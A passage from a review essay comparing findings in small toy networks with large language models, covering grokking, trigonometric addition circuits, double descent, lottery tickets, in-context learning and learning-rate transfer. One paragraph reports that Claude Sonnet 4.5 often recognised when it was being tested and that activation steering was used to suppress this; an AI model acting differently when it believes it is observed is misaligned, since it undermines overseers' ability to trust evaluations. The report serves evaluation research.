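Three one-layer transformers learned to predict sequences made up of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a three-dimensional core, and the cores were nearly orthogonal, but a linear transformation could turn one into another almost perfectly. This match is weak evidence that the networks share a mechanism, because the task makes it likely whatever mechanism they use. A network that solves the task has to distinguish four symbols,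 and if it places them at the corners of a tetrahedron, a linear transformation can always match them to the corners of any other tetrahedron.

Modular addition is a better test. Three two-layer transformers learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53. All three represented numbers as angles and addition as rotation, as in

$$a\mapsto\frac{2\pi k a}{53},$$

but they used different values of $k$. There are 26 distinct choices, and one is enough. With continued weight decay, the networks went on adding redundant rotations long after they had solved the task, until they used almost all 26. Two networks may therefore look more or less alike depending on when researchers compare them.

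Schiffman also studied six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. Schiffman searched for directions that affect one quantity, the preference for plural verbs, so finding just one direction is partly a result of the design. Reversing the direction gave stronger evidence, because it made the models use the wrong verb form in text they generated freely.

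These results suggest that researchers should expect the general form of a mechanism to recur in a large model, but not its exact location or details. Dahiya and Blondin's work fits this pattern, since a different head suppressed the repeated name in each model.

### The cases compared

The table applies the five tests to the main cases. A dash means there is no clear result or the test does not apply. A remedy's use in a large model is weak evidence that it works there unless the model is compared with a version without it. For example, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits attention gates with reducing sinks in a model with 688 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has sink logits like those in gpt-oss, but neither team reports a version of the full model without the remedy. The entry for sinks therefore relies on the comparison at 15 billion parameters.

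| Case | Matching measurements | Intermediate sizes | Same response | New prediction | Transferred remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing attention logits | Yes | Yes, to 4.8B | Yes | Divergence at 4.8B | QK-Clip, from 53B to 1T | Same failure, but the optimiser matters |
| Diverging output logits | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Probably the same failure |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes, to 13B | Yes, to 7B | Timing, to 7B | – | Same mechanism for copying |
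| Few-shot learning | Partly | Role of induction heads changes | No | – | – | Small models miss much of it |
| Attention sinks | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 1B | Right direction in OLMo, speed unclear | Gates, at 15B | Same phenomenon |
| Massive activations | – | – | – | – | – | Researchers retrained 7B models directly |
| Outlier features | Yes | Yes, to 7B | Yes, for normalisation | – | New block, at 7B | Same effect, but OPT's collapse is unexplained |
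| Superposition | Partly | – | – | Loss falls roughly as 1/width | – | Plausible |
| Truth direction | Partly | – | Partly | Two stages, but they overlap | – | Similar effect, probably another mechanism |
| Subliminal learning | Yes | – | Not for different starting weights | Partly confirmed | – | Small network explains part of it |
| Reversal curse | Yes | – | – | – | Filling in missing words, on one task | Probably the same |
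| Emergent misalignment from bad advice | Yes | Yes, 0.5B to 32B | Similar | – | – | Same effect, mechanism less certain |
| Emergent misalignment from insecure code | Mostly no | Unreliable | No | – | – | Not reliably reproduced |

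## Discoveries in toy models that were hard to find in large ones

For most of the cases in the table, researchers knew that a large model showed the effect before they looked for it in a small one. But they first found or derived grokking, double descent, lottery tickets and in-context gradient descent in small networks or simple models, and then had to find out whether large language models show them too.

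### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as the hours on a clock do after 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations. In the best-known run, it trained on half of all possible divisions and got almost all of them right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it was still close to guessing on the other half, and it took almost a million steps to get those right too. With 512 equations per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the 4,656 training equations.

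The delay depends on how much data the network trains on. On a task about reordering five objects, when networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, each percentage point of data that Power and colleagues removed made generalisation take 40 to 50 per cent longer. With much more data, accuracy on the training equations and on new ones rose together, so there was no grokking. Networks never generalised on some tasks, such as computing $x^3+xy^2+y$, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

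Weight decay helped more than anything else the researchers tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes. It may not be necessary, because the best-known run didn't use it. One proposal is that instabilities in the Adam optimiser can have a similar effect. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking, though weaker, on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that producing it on such data took much larger initial weights than anyone would normally use.

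### The circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns when it groks. Their main network had one layer with 512 neurons and added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through that data.

The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. As in the networks that Schiffman compared, this turns addition into rotation. A clock face, with modulus 12 and $k=1$, shows how it works. Each hour is 30°, so 4 becomes 120° and 10 becomes 300°. The network never adds the angles directly. It combines their cosines and sines:

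$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b=(-0.5)(0.5)-(0.866)(-0.866)=0.5,$$

$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b=(0.866)(0.5)+(-0.5)(-0.866)=0.866.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. This is correct because 4 + 10 = 14, which is 2 modulo 12. The wrap-around needs no extra step because 420° and 60° are the same angle.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score

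$$\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(w(a+b)\bigr)\cos(wc)+\sin\bigl(w(a+b)\bigr)\sin(wc).$$

On the clock face, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. Adding the scores from a second rotation with $k=5$, or 150° per hour, raises the total for 2 to 2, lowers the totals for 1 and 3 to 0, and leaves no wrong answer above 1. Extra rotations help even more with modulus 113, where a single rotation always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five rotations, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

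The final scores are a linear function of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, so the difficult part is multiplying the cosines and sines of the two inputs. The attention heads and neurons approximate these products. A formula with products of sines and cosines of a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. The network therefore uses the five rotations, and the rest of its output is mostly noise.

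Nanda and colleagues could then follow the circuit during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. From then until pass 9,400, it relied more and more on the circuit, even for pairs it had memorised, but the test loss hardly changed. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

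*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the general rule does not, so weight decay favours the general rule above a certain amount of data. The paper therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if it continued training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

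Other networks solve the same task differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use a few frequencies, while simple feed-forward networks use every available one, and changing the training settings can lead to different circuits. But in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures also groks, and its internal features fit the same trigonometric identities as those of transformers that read symbols.

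### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Language models usually read most of their training text only once or a few times, so one would not expect them to memorise it first and generalise much later, as in ordinary grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to find this pattern in realistic settings have failed.

A network can learn abruptly without having memorised anything, so sudden improvement during pretraining is not enough to establish grokking. The small transformers that Gopalani and Hu studied trained on new examples at every step, and their loss dropped suddenly on training and test data at the same time.

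Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that a weaker form of grokking does occur, which they call "local grokking". They examined ten checkpoints of Ai2's mixture-of-experts model OLMoE and agree that the model as a whole does not grok. They treated a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low, grouped texts by when this happened, and matched each group with benchmark questions on similar subjects. Accuracy on these questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had memorised later.

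Li and colleagues' method produces part of this pattern by itself. They concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and grouped them by when the answers became stable, so accuracy within a group has to rise sharply at about that point. The delay also depends on how they matched questions to texts. OLMoE can have a low loss on a text it has not yet been trained on, and they acknowledge that this is not memorisation in the usual sense. They also found that OLMoE sends different texts through increasingly similar sequences of experts after the loss has levelled off. These routes tracked benchmark performance, which makes the finding interesting whether or not one calls it grokking.

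Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues had no test set comparable to the training data, and that they fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which could have affected the results. They instead tested models on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. They trained Llama-style models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and checked whether the phrases that determine which sentence is grammatical occurred word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy sooner on pairs whose phrases occurred there than on the other pairs. When the same pairs were divided at random, the delay between the two groups was rarely as long.

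This is a cleaner comparison, but it doesn't show that the models memorised phrases before learning the rules. A phrase counted as seen if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a model may have got some of these pairs right before it reached the phrase. Phrases that occur in the text probably contain more common words, which would make them easier anyway, and random divisions can't rule this out. The delay is also short. All the transitions fell within 2,000 steps, whereas Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times as long to generalise as to memorise.

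### Trigonometry in pretrained models

The circuit turned out to be more relevant to large models than the delay that led to its discovery. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums such as 15 + 93. Components of its output rose and fell regularly with the candidate answer, mostly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A component with period 10 gives the same score to 98, 108 and 118, so it can determine the last digit but not the size of the answer. Components with long periods favour all numbers near 108, which narrows the answer to an approximate size.

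Removing these components caused the expected errors. Without the long-period components in the feed-forward outputs, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 35.9 per cent, and the wrong answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short-period components in the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent, and the errors were smaller than 6.

GPT-2 XL did not develop these features when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition alone from random weights. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 got only 54 per cent right when trained this way, but 100 per cent when it started with number vectors from a pretrained model. So the features came from pretraining on ordinary text, and a small model trained only on addition would have given the wrong idea of how the large pretrained model adds.

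*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. When numbers are split into several tokens of up to three digits, a model that adds them has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000. The sums wrap around, as in the grokking experiments, and circular features develop even without pretraining. If every number is a single token, nothing wraps around, and whether the features develop depends on the optimiser.

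Fu and colleagues also show that regular periods are weak evidence by themselves. They appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors, while it did no better than chance on the LSTM's. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random from the same frequency distribution, the transformer's vectors still had the periods, but the classifier failed on them too.

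Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, have better evidence because they intervened in the models. They describe a number's vector as a combination of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They gave GPT-J the wrong first number, then replaced its vector with the right number's. Restoring the whole vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, and restoring only the part described by the line and circles raised it by 7.21. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the representations of both numbers to the last token, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar representations of numbers in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

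Researchers could not find the step in which the model multiplies cosines and sines, so it remains a guess that these models use the trigonometric identity. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes instead that language models add using many simple rules, each implemented by a few neurons. One such rule promotes answers within a certain range. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a neuron that promotes all answers with a particular last digit implements a simple rule, and is also what a feature with period 10 would look like.

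Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with months, although these calculations should be the best place to find modular addition in a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, to work out "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same features as for ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 to February. Llama also arranges the months in a circle, so it could have found the answer by rotating halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from the question about August into an ordinary sum, Llama output 14, or sometimes 114. It also represented sums of 9 and 21 differently at this point, although both mean September. The circle of months was present at the word "August" but not where the addition took place.

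Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which form groups that each handle one period. This closely matches Nanda and colleagues' network, whose neurons also specialise in single frequencies. But the toy network's frequencies vary from run to run and suit its modulus, while Llama's periods come from the decimal system, even when it calculates with months. Llama can't reliably add modulo 12 even when asked to directly, so the small network's whole circuit would have been a poor guide to how Llama adds months.

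The grokking experiments also changed how researchers interpret training curves. If the circuit forms long before test accuracy improves, the network can be changing while the test curve is flat. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention later work in which robustness to adversarial examples, or accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, kept improving after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off.

### Double descent

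According to classical statistics, test error first falls as a model gets more parameters and then rises, because the model starts to fit the noise in its training data. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing, and called this *double descent*. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that others had observed the effect earlier.

Linear regression shows how it arises. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with random inputs, $p$ parameters, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in the training labels. If several solutions fit the data exactly, we take the one with the smallest weights. The expected test error caused by the noise is then

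$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \ (p<n-1),\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \ (p>n+1).$$

For 100 examples and a variance of 1, this gives:

| Parameters | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With about as many parameters as examples, only one solution fits the data, and it may need enormous weights to reproduce the noise. With many more parameters, there are countless exact solutions, including some with small weights. (The formula leaves out the error from what the model fails to learn about the true relationship, which can still be large.)

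This also explains why regularisation hides the effect. Weight decay penalises enormous weights, so the model no longer fits the noise exactly, and with the right amount the peak disappears. Stopping training early works in a similar way.

Single-pass training removes the peak for another reason. A language model that reads each text once can't go back and fit the noise in it, and its loss on each new batch measures how well it predicts unseen text. The training data also contains far more text than the model could fit. Even Pythia-12B, with 25 tokens per parameter, would be far to the left of the peak in the regression. Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that the well-known studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent.

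The effect does appear in language models trained on the same text often enough. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models on mostly new text plus a small portion repeated many times. At certain rates of repetition, the test loss rose in the middle of training before falling again. Repeating 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size, although 90 per cent of its training text was new. The repetition particularly damaged copying and induction heads. These results support the explanation of why ordinary scaling curves have no peak, and give developers a reason to remove duplicates from their data.

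Because of double descent, researchers also came to believe that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a model's solution is, and that a model that fits noisy data exactly does not always predict badly.

### Lottery tickets

Researchers have long known that they can remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2019) asked whether the remaining weights could have been trained on their own from the start. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. In small image classifiers, they found subnetworks that had less than 10 to 20 per cent of the weights but matched the full network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. These "winning tickets" did worse when given new random starting values, so the initial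 values mattered as well as the choice of which weights to keep.

Resetting the weights to their initial random values failed in larger networks. Later in 2019, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues reported in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the method worked if they instead reset the weights to a checkpoint from early in training, between 0.1 and 7 per cent of the way through. With this change they could remove 80 per cent of the weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. But this weakens the original claim considerably, because the subnetwork now depends on what the full network learned in its first steps instead of starting from random values.

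The method doesn't save computation either, because finding the ticket requires training the full network. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, reaching 21 per cent takes seven rounds of training. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to identify tickets before training have made little progress, and that current hardware might not run such irregular networks much faster. They quote Frankle as saying in 2023 that people should no longer research lottery tickets, though the paper still has lessons for how to do science.

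The need for an early checkpoint is one of the more useful results because it shows that something important happens in the first few per cent of training. Jeffares and van der Schaar also say the idea that a few weights matter most influenced research on quantisation and on fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model. They think such phenomena should be studied for these wider benefits rather than to solve each effect as a separate puzzle.

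### In-context learning as gradient descent

Induction heads explain how a model copies from its context, but not how it could infer a numerical rule from examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed that attention can do this by imitating a step of training. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a linear rule $y=w\cdot x$, followed by a new input $x$. Starting from $w=0$, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

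$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i,\qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad w_1\cdot x=\sum_i\frac{\eta}{N}\,y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention head without a softmax multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are the $x_i$, the query is $x$ and the values are $\eta y_i/N$, the head's output is exactly this prediction. The model's own weights don't change, and the updated $w_1$ exists only implicitly in the sum.

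One step of gradient descent is often not enough. If the rule is $w=(2,3)$ and the examples are (1, 0) with answer 2 and (1, 1) with answer 5, a step with $\eta/N=1$ gives $w_1=(7,5)$, which predicts 5 instead of 3 for the input (0, 1). More layers can carry out more steps. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random linear rules, its predictions nearly matched those of one well-chosen step of gradient descent. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a version of it that also rescales the inputs between steps.

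In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that something similar happens in pretrained language models. They found that putting examples in the prompt changed the models' internal vectors and attention in similar ways to fine-tuning on those examples. Deutch and colleagues (2023) applied such measures to untrained models in *In-Context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. The untrained models got comparable similarity scores although they can't learn from examples in the prompt, so the scores are weak evidence of how trained models learn from them.

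Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea in LLaMA-7B and concluded against it in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* A language model's answers often depend on the order of the examples, while the sum above does not. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples also changed its predictions differently than putting the examples in the prompt did. They also objected that von Oswald and colleagues trained their models specifically to learn from examples, while language models acquire this ability from ordinary text.

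These tests are evidence against the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning the whole model. Some layers could still perform gradient descent on a small implicit model, which is closer to what von Oswald and colleagues showed. Even then, the order of the examples could matter, because earlier examples can't attend to later ones. But nobody has found such an implicit model in a language model trained on ordinary text, and the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied suggest that these models often recognise a task they already know instead of learning a new one.

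Even for linear regression, gradient descent may be the wrong description of what transformers do. Fu, Chen, Jia and Sharan (2023) trained ordinary transformers on linear regression and compared the predictions after each layer with those of several known algorithms. This is a better test than comparing only the final answers, which can be the same for two different algorithms. The transformers improved much faster per layer than gradient descent does per step, at about the rate of a version of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

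Some recent language models do perform gradient descent on their context, because their developers built it in. Their *delta-rule* layers keep a matrix $S$ as a memory and update it at every token with key $k$ and value $v$:

$$S\leftarrow S-\beta\,(Sk-v)\,k^{\top}.$$

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on $\tfrac12\lVert Sk-v\rVert^2$, the error in recalling $v$ from $k$, with step size $\beta$. Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from the Kimi team, uses a refined version of the rule in most of its layers. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues did not lead to these layers, since the delta rule is older, but it describes them better than it describes the models it was meant to explain.

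## Which direction yields more, and why

Grokking, double descent and lottery tickets have had little direct use in training language models. That seems to favour starting from large models, but the edge of stability and a rule for transferring learning rates, which also didn't begin in large models, hold up much better in language-model training.

### The case for starting from large models

If an effect ruins a large model's predictions or makes its training fail, it is clearly real and important. Researchers can measure it before they build a small model, and each measurement rules out some explanations. Attention sinks persisted when Xiao and colleagues replaced the opening tokens with line breaks, so any toy model in which sinks depend on the meaning of those tokens must be wrong. Suppose 100 toy models produce something like a sink, and each of three independent measurements has an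 80 per cent chance of excluding any wrong model. On average, fewer than one wrong model would pass all three.

The large model is also needed to check the answer. Toy-model research can go on for a long time without testing a real language model, and its neat hypotheses may then describe nothing outside the toy. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about a Google DeepMind team's work, Nanda warns that researchers easily fool themselves and that even a true finding may be useless. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how well they reconstruct a model's activations, and Nanda says this taught them little. They learned more once they tried to use the autoencoders.

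The team now picks a long-term goal and a *proxy task*, a concrete test on current models that stands in for that goal. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that shows whether they have found anything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement, also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

Nanda's main example is an effect that researchers could study only in recent, capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so the evaluation became informative again. The method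 needed no small model, but it doesn't explain how Claude recognises tests or why training gave it that ability.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* responds to this change of course by defending the goal of understanding networks completely. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening, and cites progress in finding simpler circuits that describe a network's behaviour more faithfully. This dispute is partly about what counts as a result, so it would remain even if everyone worked on models of the same size.

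### The case for starting small

Complete understanding is so far possible only in small networks. If a network learns a short logical formula, researchers know what it should compute and can sometimes trace everything it does. Findings from an easily studied case can apply more widely, as Mendel's rules of inheritance did. He worked them out from peas, which were easy to cross and had traits that were easy to count, but they apply to many other species. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but biologists still use mice because they can run controlled experiments on them that they can't run on people.

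Simon and colleagues argue that solvable cases supply concepts and mathematics that researchers can then look for in realistic networks. In a linear network with two layers, for example, training picks up the components of a task separately under suitable starting conditions. If a component has strength $s$ in the data and the network has so far learned an amount $a$ of it,

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right),$$

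where $a_0$ is the starting value and $t_{1/2}$ is the time until the network has learned half the component. Starting from 0.001, a component of strength 4 takes 1.04 units of time, and one of strength 1 takes 3.45. The network therefore learns strong components first, with long pauses between them. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and the formula suggests a reason.

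Some solvable cases are larger than any real network. Many calculations become easier for a network with infinitely many neurons per layer, because one can then describe the neurons as a population. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists see practical networks as rough approximations of infinite ones. If this view is right, a very wide model is closer to the solvable case than a narrow one, so the concern is whether a result holds in narrower networks, rather than the usual concern of whether a toy result holds in larger ones. Simon and colleagues call the view an unproven hypothesis. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit they couldn't get another way.

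Liu links small and large networks through intermediate cases. Liu also expects complex networks on simple data to be almost trivial to understand once researchers understand simple networks on simple data, because the complex networks combine parts that are already understood. Massive activations are a reason to doubt this, because they arise from several parts of the network working together, and researchers found them in trained models instead of deriving them from the parts.

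### The edge of stability

The *sharpness* of a loss is its curvature in the most strongly curved direction, given by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the loss along this direction is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$x\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,x,$$

which shrinks $x$ only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 150, $x$ halves and changes sign at every step. At 210 it grows by 10 per cent per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

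Classical theory therefore recommends a learning rate low enough to stay below the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained standard image classifiers on the whole training set at every step. Sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods.

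Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training doesn't diverge. A simplified version of their argument lets the sharpness $S$ depend on a second weight $y$, so that the loss is $\tfrac12S(y)\,x^2$. One step on $y$ then changes the sharpness by about

$$\Delta S\approx-\tfrac12\,\eta\,S'(y)^2\,x^2 .$$

The more $x$ oscillates, the more the sharpness falls. Once it drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down and the rest of the loss can push the sharpness up again. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained rigorously why training on it ends with a sharpness close to $2/\eta$. The reason sharpness rises initially is less clear. According to Simon and colleagues, there are proofs for deep linear networks but no quantitative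 explanation for realistic ones.

The theory predicts that sharpness should keep rising in large models, because developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which raises the limit. Most earlier studies used networks of about 10 million parameters because sharpness takes a lot of computation to measure. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss to find. In the checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, curvature measured this way fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training, as predicted. This is weaker evidence for the theory than curvature staying at the limit would be, because something else could also make curvature rise.

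Kalra and colleagues also used the measure to help decide how much of the original web text to mix in when training OLMo-2 7B further on mathematics, so as not to damage its general knowledge. About 70 per cent web text allowed the largest step before the loss rose on any of the tasks they compared. In training runs of a billion tokens, about 60 per cent gave the best balance.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the limit itself on more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. The simple limit of $2/\eta$ did not apply because these models were trained with Adam on small batches. So the researchers replaced the loss at each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated training on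 it at several learning rates. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so real training in that run was close to the limit.

Many, but not all, checkpoints were near the limit. Training moved away from it when the learning rate had fallen far enough or the batches were small. At very high learning rates, training went far beyond the limit and ended with a higher loss. Training is therefore at the edge of stability for much of a typical run, but often not at the end.

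The optimiser matters too. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Muon without momentum in models of up to 1 billion parameters. A generalised form of sharpness still rose and levelled off, but it no longer determined how successive updates were aligned, so this part of the theory needs separate work.

This result supports starting with small networks, but not with invented toy tasks. Cohen and colleagues found the effect by measuring ordinary image classifiers, and others built simpler models to explain it. Although the networks were small, Simon and colleagues class this work as "top-down" theory, meaning theory that starts from an observation.

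### Learning rates that carry over to wider models

Developers would like to choose the learning rate using small models, but the best value changes as layers get wider. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best rate for simple image classifiers shifted about tenfold between layers of 256 and 8,192 neurons. The widest network performed very badly at the narrowest network's best rate.

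The remedy came from a calculation about infinitely wide networks. Each output of a hidden layer is a sum over the $n$ neurons of the layer before:

$$h_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Adam changes each weight by roughly $\eta$, however large its gradient is. If these changes line up with the inputs, $h_i$ changes by an amount proportional to $\eta n$, so the learning rate should fall in proportion to $1/n$. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector by looking up a row of numbers, with no sum over $n$, so its learning rate should stay the same. Going from 256 to 8,192 neurons would mean dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by 32 and keeping the embedding layer's the same.

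The *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, applies this reasoning to every part of the network. It predicts that the best settings for a narrow model will also be close to the best for wider ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Other differences in training could also have contributed to the better results, but the experiments across widths support the prediction directly.

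μP works even where its derivation doesn't apply. The derivation assumes few training steps compared with the width, weight changes that line up fully with the inputs, and a fixed amount of data. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that none of these holds in ordinary training. They identified four differences between μP and a standard recipe that lowers all learning rates with width, and tested all 16 combinations. Most of the benefit came from the embedding layer. When they raised only its learning rate, the standard recipe transferred about as well as μP, and when they lowered it in μP, training became unstable again.

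Weight decay may matter even more in long runs. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates transfer well only if the effect of weight decay doesn't shrink along with the learning rate. It traces the problem to large batches, for which weight changes don't line up with the inputs as μP's derivation assumes. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which μP helped mainly early in training unless developers adjusted weight decay. Theorists thus found a useful rule by studying an idealised case, but it took experiments on ordinary transformers to find out why the rule works.

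### Toy effects as tests of general theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers often study toy effects for the wrong reason. If an effect causes no trouble in practice, an explanation that covers only that effect is of little use. To illustrate this, they "explain" both double descent and grokking by counting the weights that round to prime numbers. In their examples this count closely tracks test performance, although nobody would expect it to predict anything else.

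They also note that a list of every weight, activation and update is already a complete explanation of any network. Researchers can predict the network's behaviour exactly from the list, but they learn no general principle from it. This weakens the claim that small networks are valuable because researchers can trace them completely. The tracing has to lead to findings that also apply to other networks.

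Jeffares and van der Schaar would use toy effects to test broad theories instead. Double descent was useful because it conflicted with the classical view of model size and test error. The edge of stability is useful for the same reason, because it contradicts much of optimisation theory, which assumes that the learning rate must stay below $2/\lambda$. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that even if nobody can know in advance which theories will be useful, a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

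Their three cases can't show how often toy effects matter in large models. They deliberately chose effects that are not prominent in practice, so it is unsurprising that these effects have had little direct use.

### Comparing the yields

One can compare the two approaches by asking what share of the effects each finds ends up as an explained effect in a large model. For effects first seen in large models, let $r$ be the share that researchers can reproduce in a small one and $e$ the share of those that they then explain. For effects first seen in toys, let $t$ be the share that they explain and $x$ the share that also exist in large models. Then

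$$Y_{\text{large}}=r\,e,\qquad Y_{\text{toy}}=t\,x .$$

Nobody knows these four numbers. The values below are invented to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumptions | Reproduced small | Then explained | Yield from large models | Explained in the toy | Exist in large models | Yield from toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
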